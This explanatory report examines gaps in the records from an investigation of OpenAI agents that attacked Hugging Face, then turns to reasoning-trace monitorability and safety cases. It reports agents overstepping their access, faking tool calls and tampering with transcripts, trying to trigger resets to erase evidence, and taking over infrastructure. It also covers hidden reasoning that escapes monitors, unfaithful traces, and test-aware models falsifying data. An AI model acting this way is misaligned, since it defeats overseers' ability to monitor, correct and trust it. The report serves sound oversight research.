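During the second visit, the investigators took a random sample of 100 messages from the board and tried to find each message's author in the transcripts. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could find authors for only three of them. OpenAI later searched more carefully and found six. It then repeated the search on 2,000 messages, of which about 300 were clearly about the attack. It traced a quarter of those and, allowing for matches it had missed, estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30%.

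The three searches gave 20%, 40% and 25%, all of which implied that most of the relevant activity was missing. The spread shows how unreliable a sample of 15 is and how much the result depends on how thorough the search is. OpenAI's figure is fairly credible because the company had little reason to exaggerate the gaps in data it had supplied.

OpenAI invited the investigators back for a third visit and gave them 1,196 transcripts, which it had selected with a simple search for the location of the message board. Some of these were also in the earlier set of 285, so the two sets together contained about 1,300 transcripts. The investigators learned only on this visit that agents had successfully altered some of the transcripts, so a report based on the first 285 would have left out one of their main findings.

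They also repeated the tracing test with a new random sample of 100 messages. An AI agent searched the transcripts and found the exact action that had written 93 of the messages. For another six it found the likely author but not the action, and for the remaining one it found no author. The investigators concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, but that the transcripts captured only a bit over 90% of it. The figures differ because many transcripts were incomplete. Some stopped early, and some had lost recent activity when an agent's computing environment reset. One message was posted about three and a half hours after its author's transcript ended.

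The standard 95% confidence interval for 93 out of 100 is about 86% to 97%. The investigators also used a different method to estimate the losses from resets and got 3–4% of the agents' activity, which fits the tracing result. Outsiders cannot fully check that estimate because OpenAI redacted parts of the method to protect its intellectual property.

The larger uncertainty is what the 90% figure covers. The investigators sampled messages on one board, so they measured how much of that board's activity their transcripts captured. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board could have escaped both OpenAI's final search and the test of that search's completeness, although the earlier search for signs of intrusion might have caught it. OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages that passed through the package server. The investigators thought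 this plausible but did not check it carefully, and they found that agents had also exchanged files through outside services.

The losses were also spread unevenly. Missing endings make it harder to learn the agents' final answers, which the investigators did not examine closely. The resets are more troubling because some agents tried to trigger them to erase recent activity. The investigators found no sign that any agent succeeded. If one had, the activity it tried to erase would be missing from the transcripts, and the remaining 90% would contain little evidence of it.

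### Altered records and unread records

The investigators found faked tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, and every faked call was a small, obvious test. They also looked for subtler alterations and found none, but acknowledged that sufficiently skilful tampering might leave no trace in a transcript. They argued that agents were unlikely to have gone straight from crude tests to perfect concealment, so there should have been cases in between.

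That argument from absence is reasonable, but its strength depends on how likely the search was to find such cases. An earlier search for deception missed the alterations, and the later search that found the 96 missed at least one agent that the investigators knew had altered its transcript.

Even when a record exists, investigators may not have read all of it. Semafor estimated that the transcripts contained about as much text as 10,000 novels. The investigators had $400,000 in credits, or roughly $300 per transcript, which paid for AI agents to do most of the reading. The humans read selected passages and many of the messages, but they didn't have time to go through much of the analysis from some of the searches they had commissioned.

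The AI agents used for the analysis were unreliable. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. When one agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent label, the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. Most of the analysis used GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents in the incident. OpenAI had deactivated the main model and said that even its own researchers could not access it.

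The report repeatedly says what its authors could not rule out:

| What remained possible | Why the evidence left it open | What the investigators concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Agents altered transcripts in subtler ways | Skilful alteration might leave no trace | They found only small, obvious tests |
| Agents edited or deleted messages on the board | Agents had administrator access by July 19, and OpenAI copied the board on July 20 | Material changes were unlikely |
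| Agents edited or deleted their transcripts afterwards | Agents compromised more of OpenAI's infrastructure after July 13 | They detected no successful case |
| Agents triggered resets to erase their activity | A successful reset would remove its own evidence | Probably none succeeded by July 13, but later success was possible |
| Other models took part | Every transcript came from one of two models | Any such share was small |
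| Agents tried harder to deceive people | The searches could miss a few isolated cases | They found only rare and fairly weak examples |
| GPT-5.6 Sol misled the investigators | They could check only part of its work | They noticed no specific lie |

Some of these possibilities are more worrying than others. If agents had crudely altered hundreds of transcripts, the investigators would very probably have noticed, but they could not have detected a single perfect alteration. Several other possibilities concern the week after July 13, when agents gained more control over OpenAI's systems. More transcripts from the agreed period would not have shown whether these had happened.

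### Who set the terms

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report except a high-level description of the inquiry's scope and terms. The investigators' private version contained more than 100 quotations from the agents' reasoning traces, and OpenAI limited the published version to 30. The investigators stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. Readers therefore have the investigators' assurance about the redactions, which is better than having only OpenAI's.

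Critics objected that the terms were too narrow for an independent inquiry. The company under investigation chose the dates, kept control over publication and excluded the agents' takeover of parts of its own infrastructure, arguably the more alarming episode. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, argued that AI companies could give outsiders access, since outsiders already get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about intellectual property.

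The criticism seems right that 90% coverage within the agreed period is no evidence about what happened outside it, and that the report does not clear OpenAI's other agents. It is a weaker reason to dismiss the findings, many of which embarrassed OpenAI. A narrow inquiry can also be quicker. The Decoder reported that METR had said a full investigation might take weeks or months and a smaller one could give the public basic facts sooner. OpenAI also supplied far more data than it had at first, though after the investigators had documented how much was missing.

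Wijk and colleagues also worried that their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. They said this worry had influenced judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stood by their substantive claims. Readers therefore have reason to be cautious about inferring anything from what the report leaves out, since some omissions may reflect tact.

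### Kept, partial and absent records elsewhere

Other incidents in 2026 left investigators with very different amounts of evidence. Anthropic discovered incidents involving its own agents by rereading transcripts it had kept. Rereading can reveal problems that nobody recognised at the time, as long as the transcripts are kept until someone knows what to look for.

Outsiders who investigate without the developer's help must rely on public traces. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts on a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Someone had deleted the pages, but the researchers rebuilt them using the wiki's edit history. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode.

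The public records were less helpful for identifying who wrote the posts. About half the accounts had names that implied ties to OpenAI, and server logs linked much of the traffic to the Microsoft cloud service that OpenAI uses. The Next Web called this suggestive but not conclusive, since anyone can choose such a name and many other companies use the same cloud. It found the agents' behaviour more convincing because they shared ways around restrictions and set up backup pages when moderators began removing content.

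An edit history also shows only what agents posted, not what they read or downloaded elsewhere, so the researchers could not use it to rule out access to sensitive data. The dates of the activity were also uncertain. Fortune (2026) reported that later findings pointed to agent activity before and after the period in the researchers' original report. Without a list of the agents' runs to sample from, the researchers could keep finding more activity but could not estimate how much they had missed.

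When researchers from METR and Redwood Research began a later review of OpenAI's internal monitoring, the company was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It has since begun to monitor these runs for its most capable models. An unmonitored run may still have a transcript, which an investigator can read afterward with extra work. If OpenAI kept no transcript, the investigator would need a record from another system the agent had used, and many training runs may not have left one.

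## What an absent reasoning trace should count for

A transcript can be complete except for the model's reasoning trace. The evaluator then knows what the model answered and which tools it used, but has no text that might explain why. How much this matters depends on why the trace is absent and what the evaluator could have learned from it.

### How a trace is produced, and why there may be none

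A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To produce each token, it runs the text so far through a fixed stack of layers, then adds the token to the text and repeats. Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that a single pass can do only a limited amount of calculation. On a hard problem, the model therefore writes intermediate results in a reasoning trace, which becomes part of its input for later passes.

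*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper with authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argued that an ordinary model can carry out long chains of reasoning only by writing them in its trace, and that the most severe harms usually require such reasoning. A reader of the trace therefore has a chance of noticing an intention to misbehave. The paper also warned that this method misses some misbehaviour and may stop working as developers change how they build models.

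An evaluator may lack a trace for four reasons:

| Why there is no trace | What the evaluator could ask for | What the gap itself suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The provider hides or summarises it | The raw trace, under a confidentiality agreement | Little, if the provider treats every user the same way |
| Nobody stored it | A new run, although its trace may differ from the lost one | This depends on the retention policy and the date of deletion |
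| The model answered without writing one | A test of what the model can do without a trace | The model probably didn't need long written reasoning |
| The model did the work internally, in a form that is not text | Details of the architecture, or readings of the model's internal activity | Little about this run, but any trace from this model may omit a lot |

Providers differ in how much of a model's reasoning they show. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems in use, reports that OpenAI's programming interface returns only summaries, Google's returns a cryptographic signature instead of the text, and Anthropic's has a mode that returns the raw trace. A summary is a weak substitute for the raw trace. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that it may leave out hedging and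 self-corrections and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was.

OpenAI has hidden raw traces from users since its first reasoning model, o1-preview, so a hidden trace is about as likely for a safe OpenAI model as for an unsafe one (a likelihood ratio close to 1). A provider that normally gave an evaluator raw traces but withheld them for one test would deserve more suspicion.

An empty trace can count in the developer's favour. Schulz (2025) proposed a safety argument in two parts: the model lacks dangerous capabilities when it works without a trace, and a monitor would detect any dangerous capability that needs one. If testers have shown the first part to be true, an empty trace is good evidence that the model did nothing dangerous in that run.

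An empty reasoning trace becomes weaker evidence that a model did not work through a problem as models learn to do more without writing. For OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated the length of competition maths problem that a model can solve half the time without written reasoning. The estimate was 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9 minutes for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. If the trace is empty, Sol therefore probably did not solve a twenty-minute problem, but Astra could have. AISI cautioned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure.

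### The reports about Astra's architecture

Two days before Astra's release in September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique let the model reveal less of its thinking. The technique, called recurrent depth, sends the text through the same layers several times before the model writes a token, so more of the calculation happens between tokens. Engineers call such a model a looped transformer.

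Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, did not deny the report. He replied that the depth of Astra's computation, roughly the number of steps it can take in sequence before writing a token, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. GPT-4, a 2023 model, could do little in one pass.

*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, written before the release, found this reassuring because a 32-layer model looped twice should be no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model that runs once. However, it also cites an estimate that a model with 1.3 times as many layers can solve problems twice as long without a trace. At that rate, a model with twice the depth could solve problems about six times as long. The estimate is rough, and repeating layers probably helps less than adding new ones. Even so, Pachocki's factor of two is a limit on depth, and the amount of unwritten reasoning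 could grow by much more.

Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood Research scientist who also worked on the Hugging Face investigation, asked whether OpenAI could easily raise the number of loops later. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* describes some looped designs in which the computation for a new token can use the deepest results from earlier tokens. Hidden reasoning could then continue through a whole run, with arbitrary filler as the visible text, even if the number of loops per token stayed low.

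These remain possibilities. Davies and Bearman (2026) noted in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, updated through October, that OpenAI had not categorically confirmed the looped design and that no developer had confirmed using an architecture that reasons outside text in a frontier model. An evaluator therefore shouldn't presume that Astra's traces omit important reasoning because of its architecture, but has good reason to ask for the details. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* offers a way to estimate how much step-by-step work a model can do without writing it down, and developers could disclose that estimate.

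Architecture is only part of the explanation. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that predict text better can also do more without a trace, and concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent. Evaluators should therefore expect more short and empty traces, even from companies that withhold nothing.

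### Why a trace is not a log

An examiner can often check a log entry against another system's records, but nobody has a second record of how a model reached its answer. Even a complete, unaltered reasoning trace may not describe the computation that produced the answer.

Davies and Bearman list three ways this can happen. The model may settle on an answer and then write a justification for it. It may need the extra computation that writing allows, while the words have little to do with that computation. Or it may encode information in its choice of words that an ordinary reader would not notice. Each requires a different test, so Davies and Bearman recommend that developers report a set of results instead of a single score.

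The best-known test looks for after-the-fact justification. Researchers ask a model the same question with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favours answer C. If the hint changes the answer, a faithful trace should mention the hint. In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, reasoning models usually left it out. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) summarises the study as finding that models disclosed the hint in only 1–20% of cases.

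Later results vary widely. The same paper cites a 2026 evaluation by Young of 12 models with publicly downloadable weights, whose faithfulness rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Training method predicted the rate better than model size did. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment with 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a model that reliably discloses one kind of hint will disclose another.

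OpenAI found a similar problem in Astra. When testers introduced a change in a set of health questions involving a patient's opinion, Astra's answers shifted, but the reasons in its traces looked independent of the change. However, Astra's final answers cited the change more often than Sol's did. In this case, the evaluator would have lost little if the traces had been missing, because the final answers contained the more useful evidence.

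A trace may also be connected to the computation and still be hard to use. Li and colleagues studied 200 tasks in which a model looked for security flaws in code. In one open-weight model, they found a direction in the internal activity that was associated with the written step of identifying a flaw. Suppressing that direction changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. This is modest evidence that the step had influenced the answer.

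They then asked a jury of three AI models to grade the reasoning. The jury had the code, the trace, the model's answer and a reference answer, yet it gave the right grade only 42% of the time. Grading every analysis as correct would have been right 53% of the time. Human reviewers judged 34 analyses from this model and two others to be wrong, and the jury identified only four of them. A human expert with the same material agreed with the reviewers much more often than the jury did.

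An evaluator who relied on that jury would therefore have lost little if the traces had been missing. How much a missing trace should count depends on what the particular evaluator would have learned from it with the tools they had.

### How much traces help examiners

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, published in December 2025, measured the benefit more directly. In its tests, one AI model, the monitor, reads the record of another model's work and answers a question whose answer the testers already know. The question may be whether a hint influenced the result, which steps the model used to solve a maths problem, or whether a program cheats on its tests.

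*Monitoring Monitorability*, the accompanying paper, scores a monitor by multiplying the share of positive cases it catches by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero. OpenAI found that reading traces could be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) later released most of the datasets and the scoring code, so outsiders can repeat much of the work on models whose traces they can see.

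Monitors that read only traces did worse with Astra than with Sol at most trace lengths, mainly because Astra wrote shorter traces and more often left them empty or nearly so. Most of the gap closed when Astra wrote longer traces. Monitors that saw only actions and outputs did better with Astra than with Sol, but those that saw everything generally did worse. Still, monitors with access to traces did substantially better overall than monitors limited to actions.

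How much a trace adds also depends on the reader and on what else is available. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites an experiment by Algaba and colleagues in which readers tried to predict whether an answer was correct. The benefit of traces and summaries varied substantially with how strong the reader was and whether it could see the original prompt. In a second case study by Li and colleagues, an appeal to authority sometimes changed a model's answer. In a small set of cases, a monitor with the traces could tell the changed answers from the unchanged ones, but so could a simple rule based only on the answers.

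### Three rules for a test passed on outputs alone

Suppose an evaluator gives an agent 600 tasks, each with an opportunity to take a forbidden action. The evaluator can see every output and tool call but has no traces. The agent never takes the forbidden action, and its developer makes three claims:

- The agent took no forbidden action during the test.
- It would do so in fewer than 0.5% of similar tasks in ordinary use.
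- It held back because it follows the rule, and not because it recognised a test.

The 0.5% comes from the rule of three, since 3/600 is 0.5%.

If the evaluator fails the agent because the traces are missing, the developer loses all three claims. This is easiest to defend when the developer has the traces, refuses to show them even in confidence, and needs the third claim for approval. OpenAI acknowledges that some questions are very hard to settle from actions alone, such as whether a model did badly on a test deliberately or because it lacked the ability. But failing the agent also discards good evidence, since the evaluator has 600 complete records of what the agent did. And the developer may have no traces to hand over if the tasks were easy enough for the agent to do without them.

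An evaluator who ignores the missing trace accepts all three claims. The argument for doing so is that traces can mislead and actions often provide enough evidence. OpenAI's tests indicate that, for many severe kinds of misbehaviour, a monitor could recognise highly destructive actions without reading a trace. This supports the first claim but not the third, which concerns the agent's reasons. The second claim is also in doubt, because an agent that recognised that it was being tested may behave differently in ordinary use.

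A test of Astra by Apollo Research, an AI evaluation organisation, shows how a missing trace can hide a major reason to doubt a good result. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), while Sol did so in 36 of 100, a large improvement judging by outputs alone. In its traces across Apollo's tests, however, Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short testing period, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

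The remaining option is to reject only the claims that depended on the trace. The first claim stands if the record of actions is complete. The second becomes a conditional claim that the rate is probably below 0.5% if the agent behaves in use as it did in the test. The third is rejected unless the developer has other evidence for it.

Li and colleagues propose a reporting format that would produce this result. Each claim comes with a "licensing statement" that names the property at issue and the material examined, and marks every link in the argument as supported, unsupported or assumed. The conclusion is then licensed, conditionally licensed or not licensed.

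Striking only the dependent claims is usually the best of the three rules, because it keeps what the evaluator observed without extending it to what nobody saw. It is harder to apply than the others because someone has to work out which claims depended on the trace, and a developer can word its claims to avoid the issue. It also doesn't settle whether to approve the agent, which depends on whether approval requires the third claim.

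### Would requiring traces reward plausible text?

If regulators fail systems that lack reasoning traces, developers will make their systems produce them. The easiest traces to produce may be explanations that satisfy a reader, whether or not they describe how the model reached its answer. A regulator could then have a complete set of traces and know less than before, because a missing trace at least made the lack of evidence obvious.

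Some evidence supports this worry. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites a 2026 result in which standard reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without reducing accuracy. Davies and Bearman warn that penalising particular content in traces can teach a model to hide its intentions without changing what it does. A requirement that led developers to train models to produce reassuring traces would add to the pressure towards unfaithful ones.

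Developers can, however, keep traces without grading them. Pachocki (2026) explains in *An Alien Mind* that if training rewards only the outcome and not the reasoning, the model has no direct incentive to hide anything in its trace. OpenAI hid traces from users mainly to preserve this condition, since public display would have created pressure to tidy them up, and secondarily to prevent competitors from training on them. On this view, a company can have a good reason to keep traces from the public, but that reason doesn't apply to an examiner who reads them in confidence and never feeds judgements about them back into training.

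A requirement could also help preserve models whose reasoning people can inspect. Davies and Bearman note that competition may push developers towards architectures that don't reason in text, because these could be faster and more capable. If developers had to give up some safety claims to sell such a model, they would have a commercial reason to keep the reasoning in text. Disclosure alone may be too weak, since OpenAI reported Astra's decline, attracted heavy criticism and released the model anyway.

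Developers may also be able to make traces more useful without training a model to satisfy a monitor. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a training stage that rewards traces for being informative about the model's own output. The method uses no monitor and no labels of good or bad reasoning. It improved monitoring in three models whose traces the researchers or earlier training had made less useful. But a trace can help a reader predict an answer without describing how the model reached it, so the results are better evidence that the traces are useful than that they are faithful.

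The objection is therefore a good reason not to score traces on how reassuring they are. It is a much weaker argument against requiring developers to store whatever traces a model writes and let an examiner read them.

### What developers promise and what evaluators receive

OpenAI says it tries not to supervise its models' reasoning, although Pachocki admits that the boundary is blurring as models mix reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AI systems. The company has also said it will not accept a further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models are aligned. The Astra system card doesn't define that limit.

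Other developers' commitments leave them similar discretion. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind may give evaluators raw traces if this is proportionate to a specific purpose, while Anthropic would "generally seek" to share architectural information highly relevant to a risk assessment. None of these statements gives an evaluator a right to a particular trace.

Davies and Bearman also audited what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclose about five matters:

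1. outside access to traces and architecture;
2. how readable the traces are;
3. how faithful they are;
4. how often monitors miss harmful behaviour;
5. how much traces improve monitoring.

No company covered all five, but at least one reported on each, so the gaps are hard to blame on technical difficulty. The companies also use different tests, so their figures are hard to compare. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) calls on all leading developers to publish, as OpenAI has, how their models' skill at predicting text relates to what the models can do without a reasoning trace.

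Some evaluators receive raw traces. Developers shared them with METR for a pilot risk assessment in early 2026, and OpenAI gave them to the investigators of the Hugging Face incident. Apollo had three days to test Astra and could see its traces on two. Apollo had no access to Sol's traces, so it had to compare Astra's awareness of being tested with that of an older model, GPT-5.5.

AISI could generally follow Astra's raw reasoning, despite its compressed style and some unclear phrases. It had more trouble with the summaries, which it planned to use for monitoring during cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI's programming interface did not provide them consistently, and on long simulated cyber tasks up to 80% were missing. An evaluator who counted each missing summary as a failed test would have measured the interface's reliability rather than the model's behavior.

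## How safety cases place the burden on the developer

A safety case is a document in which a developer argues, step by step, that people can use its system safely for a particular purpose. The developer must state each claim about the system and attach evidence to it. This makes a missing record easier to score, because the developer has already said what it was supposed to prove. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal requirement for a safety case to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The method later spread to oil platforms, railways and military aircraft.

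*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) starts from the assumption that a system is unsafe unless the developer argues convincingly that it is safe. The developer therefore bears both the burden of production and the burden of persuasion.

### From the top claim to a decision

Suppose a developer wants to sell businesses an AI agent that repairs software, and a reviewer worries that the agent could break into other companies' networks. The safety case would go through six steps:

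1. **Top claim.** The developer claims that businesses can use the agent for software repair without an unacceptable risk of a break-in, and defines "unacceptable".
2. **Sub-claims.** It divides this into two claims that are easier to check. The agent cannot complete a break-in by itself, and customers cannot give it better tools than the testers did.
3. **Argument.** It explains why the top claim follows. If the agent fails with the best tools available, it should also fail in customers' hands.
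4. **Evidence.** It supplies the results of 200 attempts on a simulated network, all of which failed, and a comparison of the testers' tools with the customers'.
5. **Challenge.** The reviewer looks for ways in which each step could be wrong.
6. **Decision.** The reviewer accepts the case, refuses it or sends it back.

Developers sometimes skip the third step, the argument, which Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* as the bridge between the evidence and the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published AI template that attaches evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack. Without the argument, a reviewer can't tell how much of the case depends on any one record.

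### When the test logs are missing

Now suppose the developer still has a spreadsheet listing 200 failures but has lost the logs. By the rule of three, 200 failures in 200 attempts put the agent's success rate below 1.5%, with 95% confidence. But the agent would also have failed if the simulated network was offline, and the logs would have shown whether it was. If half the attempts ran without a connection, only 100 count and the bound doubles to 3%. If none had a connection, the attempts put no bound on the success rate.

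The first sub-claim is now unsupported, but it may still be true. The reviewer has no evidence that the agent can break into a network, but can refuse the case without it. The developer can replace the evidence, narrow the claim or accept the refusal.

Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, list four ways to reduce a gap of this kind. The first two narrow the claim, and the others replace the evidence:

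| Action | In the example | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Change the design | Remove the agent's network access | It covers a less capable product |
| Change how people use the system | Sell only to customers who run the agent in isolation | It covers fewer uses |
| Change the argument | Add an independent test by an outside laboratory | It stays the same but has a new basis |
| Gather more evidence | Repeat the 200 attempts and keep the logs | It stays the same if the agent fails again |

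With software, the developer can often repeat the test if it still has the same version of the agent. But repeating the test is risky for the developer, because the agent might succeed this time. A developer who suspects this may prefer to narrow the claim, and a reviewer offered a narrower claim without explanation could reasonably ask why nobody repeated the test.

### Assurance deficits and defeaters

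Hawkins and colleagues use the term "assurance deficit" for any gap in knowledge that prevents complete confidence. They recommend writing a safety argument about the system and its hazards, and a linked confidence argument that gives reasons to believe the safety argument. In the example, "the agent failed 200 times" belongs in the safety argument, and "the network was connected" belongs in the confidence argument. When developers mix the two, they tend to produce long, rambling documents in which a missing element is easy to overlook.

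Some deficits are tolerable, but the developer has to show either that evidence against the claim is unlikely to exist or that the rest of the case would hold up if the claim were wrong. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an insulin pump design document written in an ordinary word processor. The software might have corrupted the file, but nobody has reported such a fault, and tests of the finished pump would reveal an error in the document anyway.

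The same reasoning applies to the possibility that patients have altered their pumps. One reason not to worry is that there are no reports of tampering, but this is weak evidence unless patients who tamper tend to say so. A much better reason is that the pump's own checks would very probably detect tampering and raise an alarm, since this doesn't depend on anyone's honesty.

The developer with the lost logs can't use either route, because nobody knows how likely a successful break-in was and the whole case depends on the test. The developer might be able to use the second route if it also had a well-tested monitor that stopped break-ins.

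A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim or a step in the argument. "The simulated network was offline" is a defeater, and no one can dismiss it because the logs are lost, which is the assurance deficit. In Bloomfield and Rushby's (2022) approach, Assurance 2.0, justification should be "indefeasible", meaning that no remaining credible doubt could change the conclusion. They also argue that confidence cannot be reduced to a single measurement.

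Safety engineers treat an open defeater, an unresolved reason to doubt part of a safety case, as unfinished work. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists the defeaters in a worked AI case and warns readers not to take the open ones as evidence that the case will fail. One defeater is that the case's target of 1 in 10,000 had no derivation or assessment of confidence. Elsewhere, the authors lacked evidence that two kinds of oversight were equivalent, so they withdrew that step.

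*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule that sounds stricter, which is that nobody can accept the remaining risk if a case has unmitigated defeaters. The two positions are compatible because an unmitigated defeater can be enough reason to withhold approval even if it provides little evidence about whether the system is dangerous.

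No developer can close every gap, so there must be a point where it may stop. British safety law requires companies to reduce risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). A company must take a further precaution unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This test is more cautious than the error-cost threshold, which compares the expected costs of two mistakes. In a prosecution under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, the defendant must prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable.

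Hawkins and colleagues apply a similar idea to evidence, so that riskier gaps receive more effort. If repeating the 200 attempts costs $20,000 and thousands of companies will use the agent, the developer would struggle to argue that the expense is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

Feakins and colleagues suggest ALARP for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. They acknowledge that even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe would seem to make the severity infinite. They think ALARP eases this problem, but that is not obvious. If the possible harm were infinite, no precaution could cost too much, and the developer could never stop adding precautions. Someone would first have to put a finite value on the harm or set a separate limit on its probability.

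### Offshore oil and the regulator's challenge

In 1988 the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in the North Sea, killing 167 people. After a public inquiry under Lord Cullen, Britain made operators of offshore installations submit a safety case to the regulator, which must accept it before they can operate. Wilkinson, who helped develop the regime as a regulator, explains in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that the law sets some rules for the document but leaves the arguments to the operator. If an operator had lost the test records for its fire pumps, it would have to test them again or justify running without the records. The regulator would not have to prove that the pumps were faulty.

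It is hard to say whether safety cases prevent accidents. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson wrote that some industries using them, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson replied that Leveson gave no source for this and that North Sea data did not support it. But both accept that rigorous studies are scarce. Major accidents are rare, and it is difficult to separate the effect of safety cases from other influences on accidents.

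Wilkinson's best evidence is a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra. It found good support for the view that safety cases improve how companies identify and control hazards, in some instances because a company had never examined its operations so systematically. It also found that some companies questioned the expense, and that in one or two instances continuing to operate might become uneconomic. This is evidence that safety cases help companies find problems, but much weaker evidence that they reduce deaths.

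Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases themselves, reject some of the criticism but consider the risk of confirmation bias a credible objection. Putting the burden on the developer naturally creates this bias, because a company that has to argue that its system is safe will look for evidence that it is. Wilkinson answers that British and Australian regulators challenge each offshore case rigorously, and that Leveson paid too little attention to their role. That seems right, but it means that how much the developer has to prove depends on how rigorously the reviewer challenges the case.

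### The Nimrod Review

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel met a hot pipe, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers. The safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

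Haddon-Cave found that the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had left 40% of the hazards in the Nimrod safety case "open" and 30% "unclassified". The fatal hazard was among those nobody had properly dealt with. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that officials signed off the supposedly complete case during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. Hardly anyone at the Nimrod's home base knew the safety case existed.

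People accepted the case because they assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying. A long record of safe flights is some evidence of safety, but much of that record came from younger aircraft under lighter use. By 2006 the fleet was ageing, the air force was using it heavily in several conflicts, and the fire broke out after the aircraft had refuelled in mid-air. The people who prepared the case were formally required to show that the aircraft was safe, but in practice they presumed it was and collected paperwork to support that presumption.

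Haddon-Cave called military safety cases in general self-fulfilling prophecies, because the people writing them argued that an aircraft was safe instead of examining what might make it unsafe. The Review recommended renaming them "Risk Cases" and having the armed forces write them with help from the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. Haddon-Cave also agreed with the York academics John McDermid and Tim Kelly that a safety case should argue that "the risks are controlled" and identify where more work is needed. He did not want to abolish safety cases and later called them "invaluable".

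A year before the Review, Kelly had already warned of the "apologetic" safety case, which admits that something doesn't work as intended and then explains why that is acceptable. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) proposes a method that makes safety-case writers look for ways the system may be unsafe, and argues that a better process will help more than new notations or tools. Feakins and colleagues note that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases.

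Wilkinson replies that the Nimrod case was seriously flawed and a poor basis for judging the whole method. This is fair, but it overlooks how much the method depends on a reviewer who is willing to reject a case, and the Ministry needed to keep the aircraft flying. Renaming the method would not have helped, but a reviewer who refused to accept a case with 40% of its hazards open might have.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

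Buhl and colleagues proposed that AI developers write a safety case before a major decision, such as releasing a system, and have an independent party review it. Their illustrative case treats a risk as unacceptable if the system has at least a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more.

Nobody could show this by watching the system in use, because by the rule of three that would take about 30 million system-years without such an event. The illustrative case is instead based on the claim that the system isn't capable of causing the harm. Experts define dangerous capabilities, and tests show that the system lacks them. The case then depends almost entirely on those tests, so losing their logs would weaken it far more than losing a few records would weaken a case based on a long history of safe operation.

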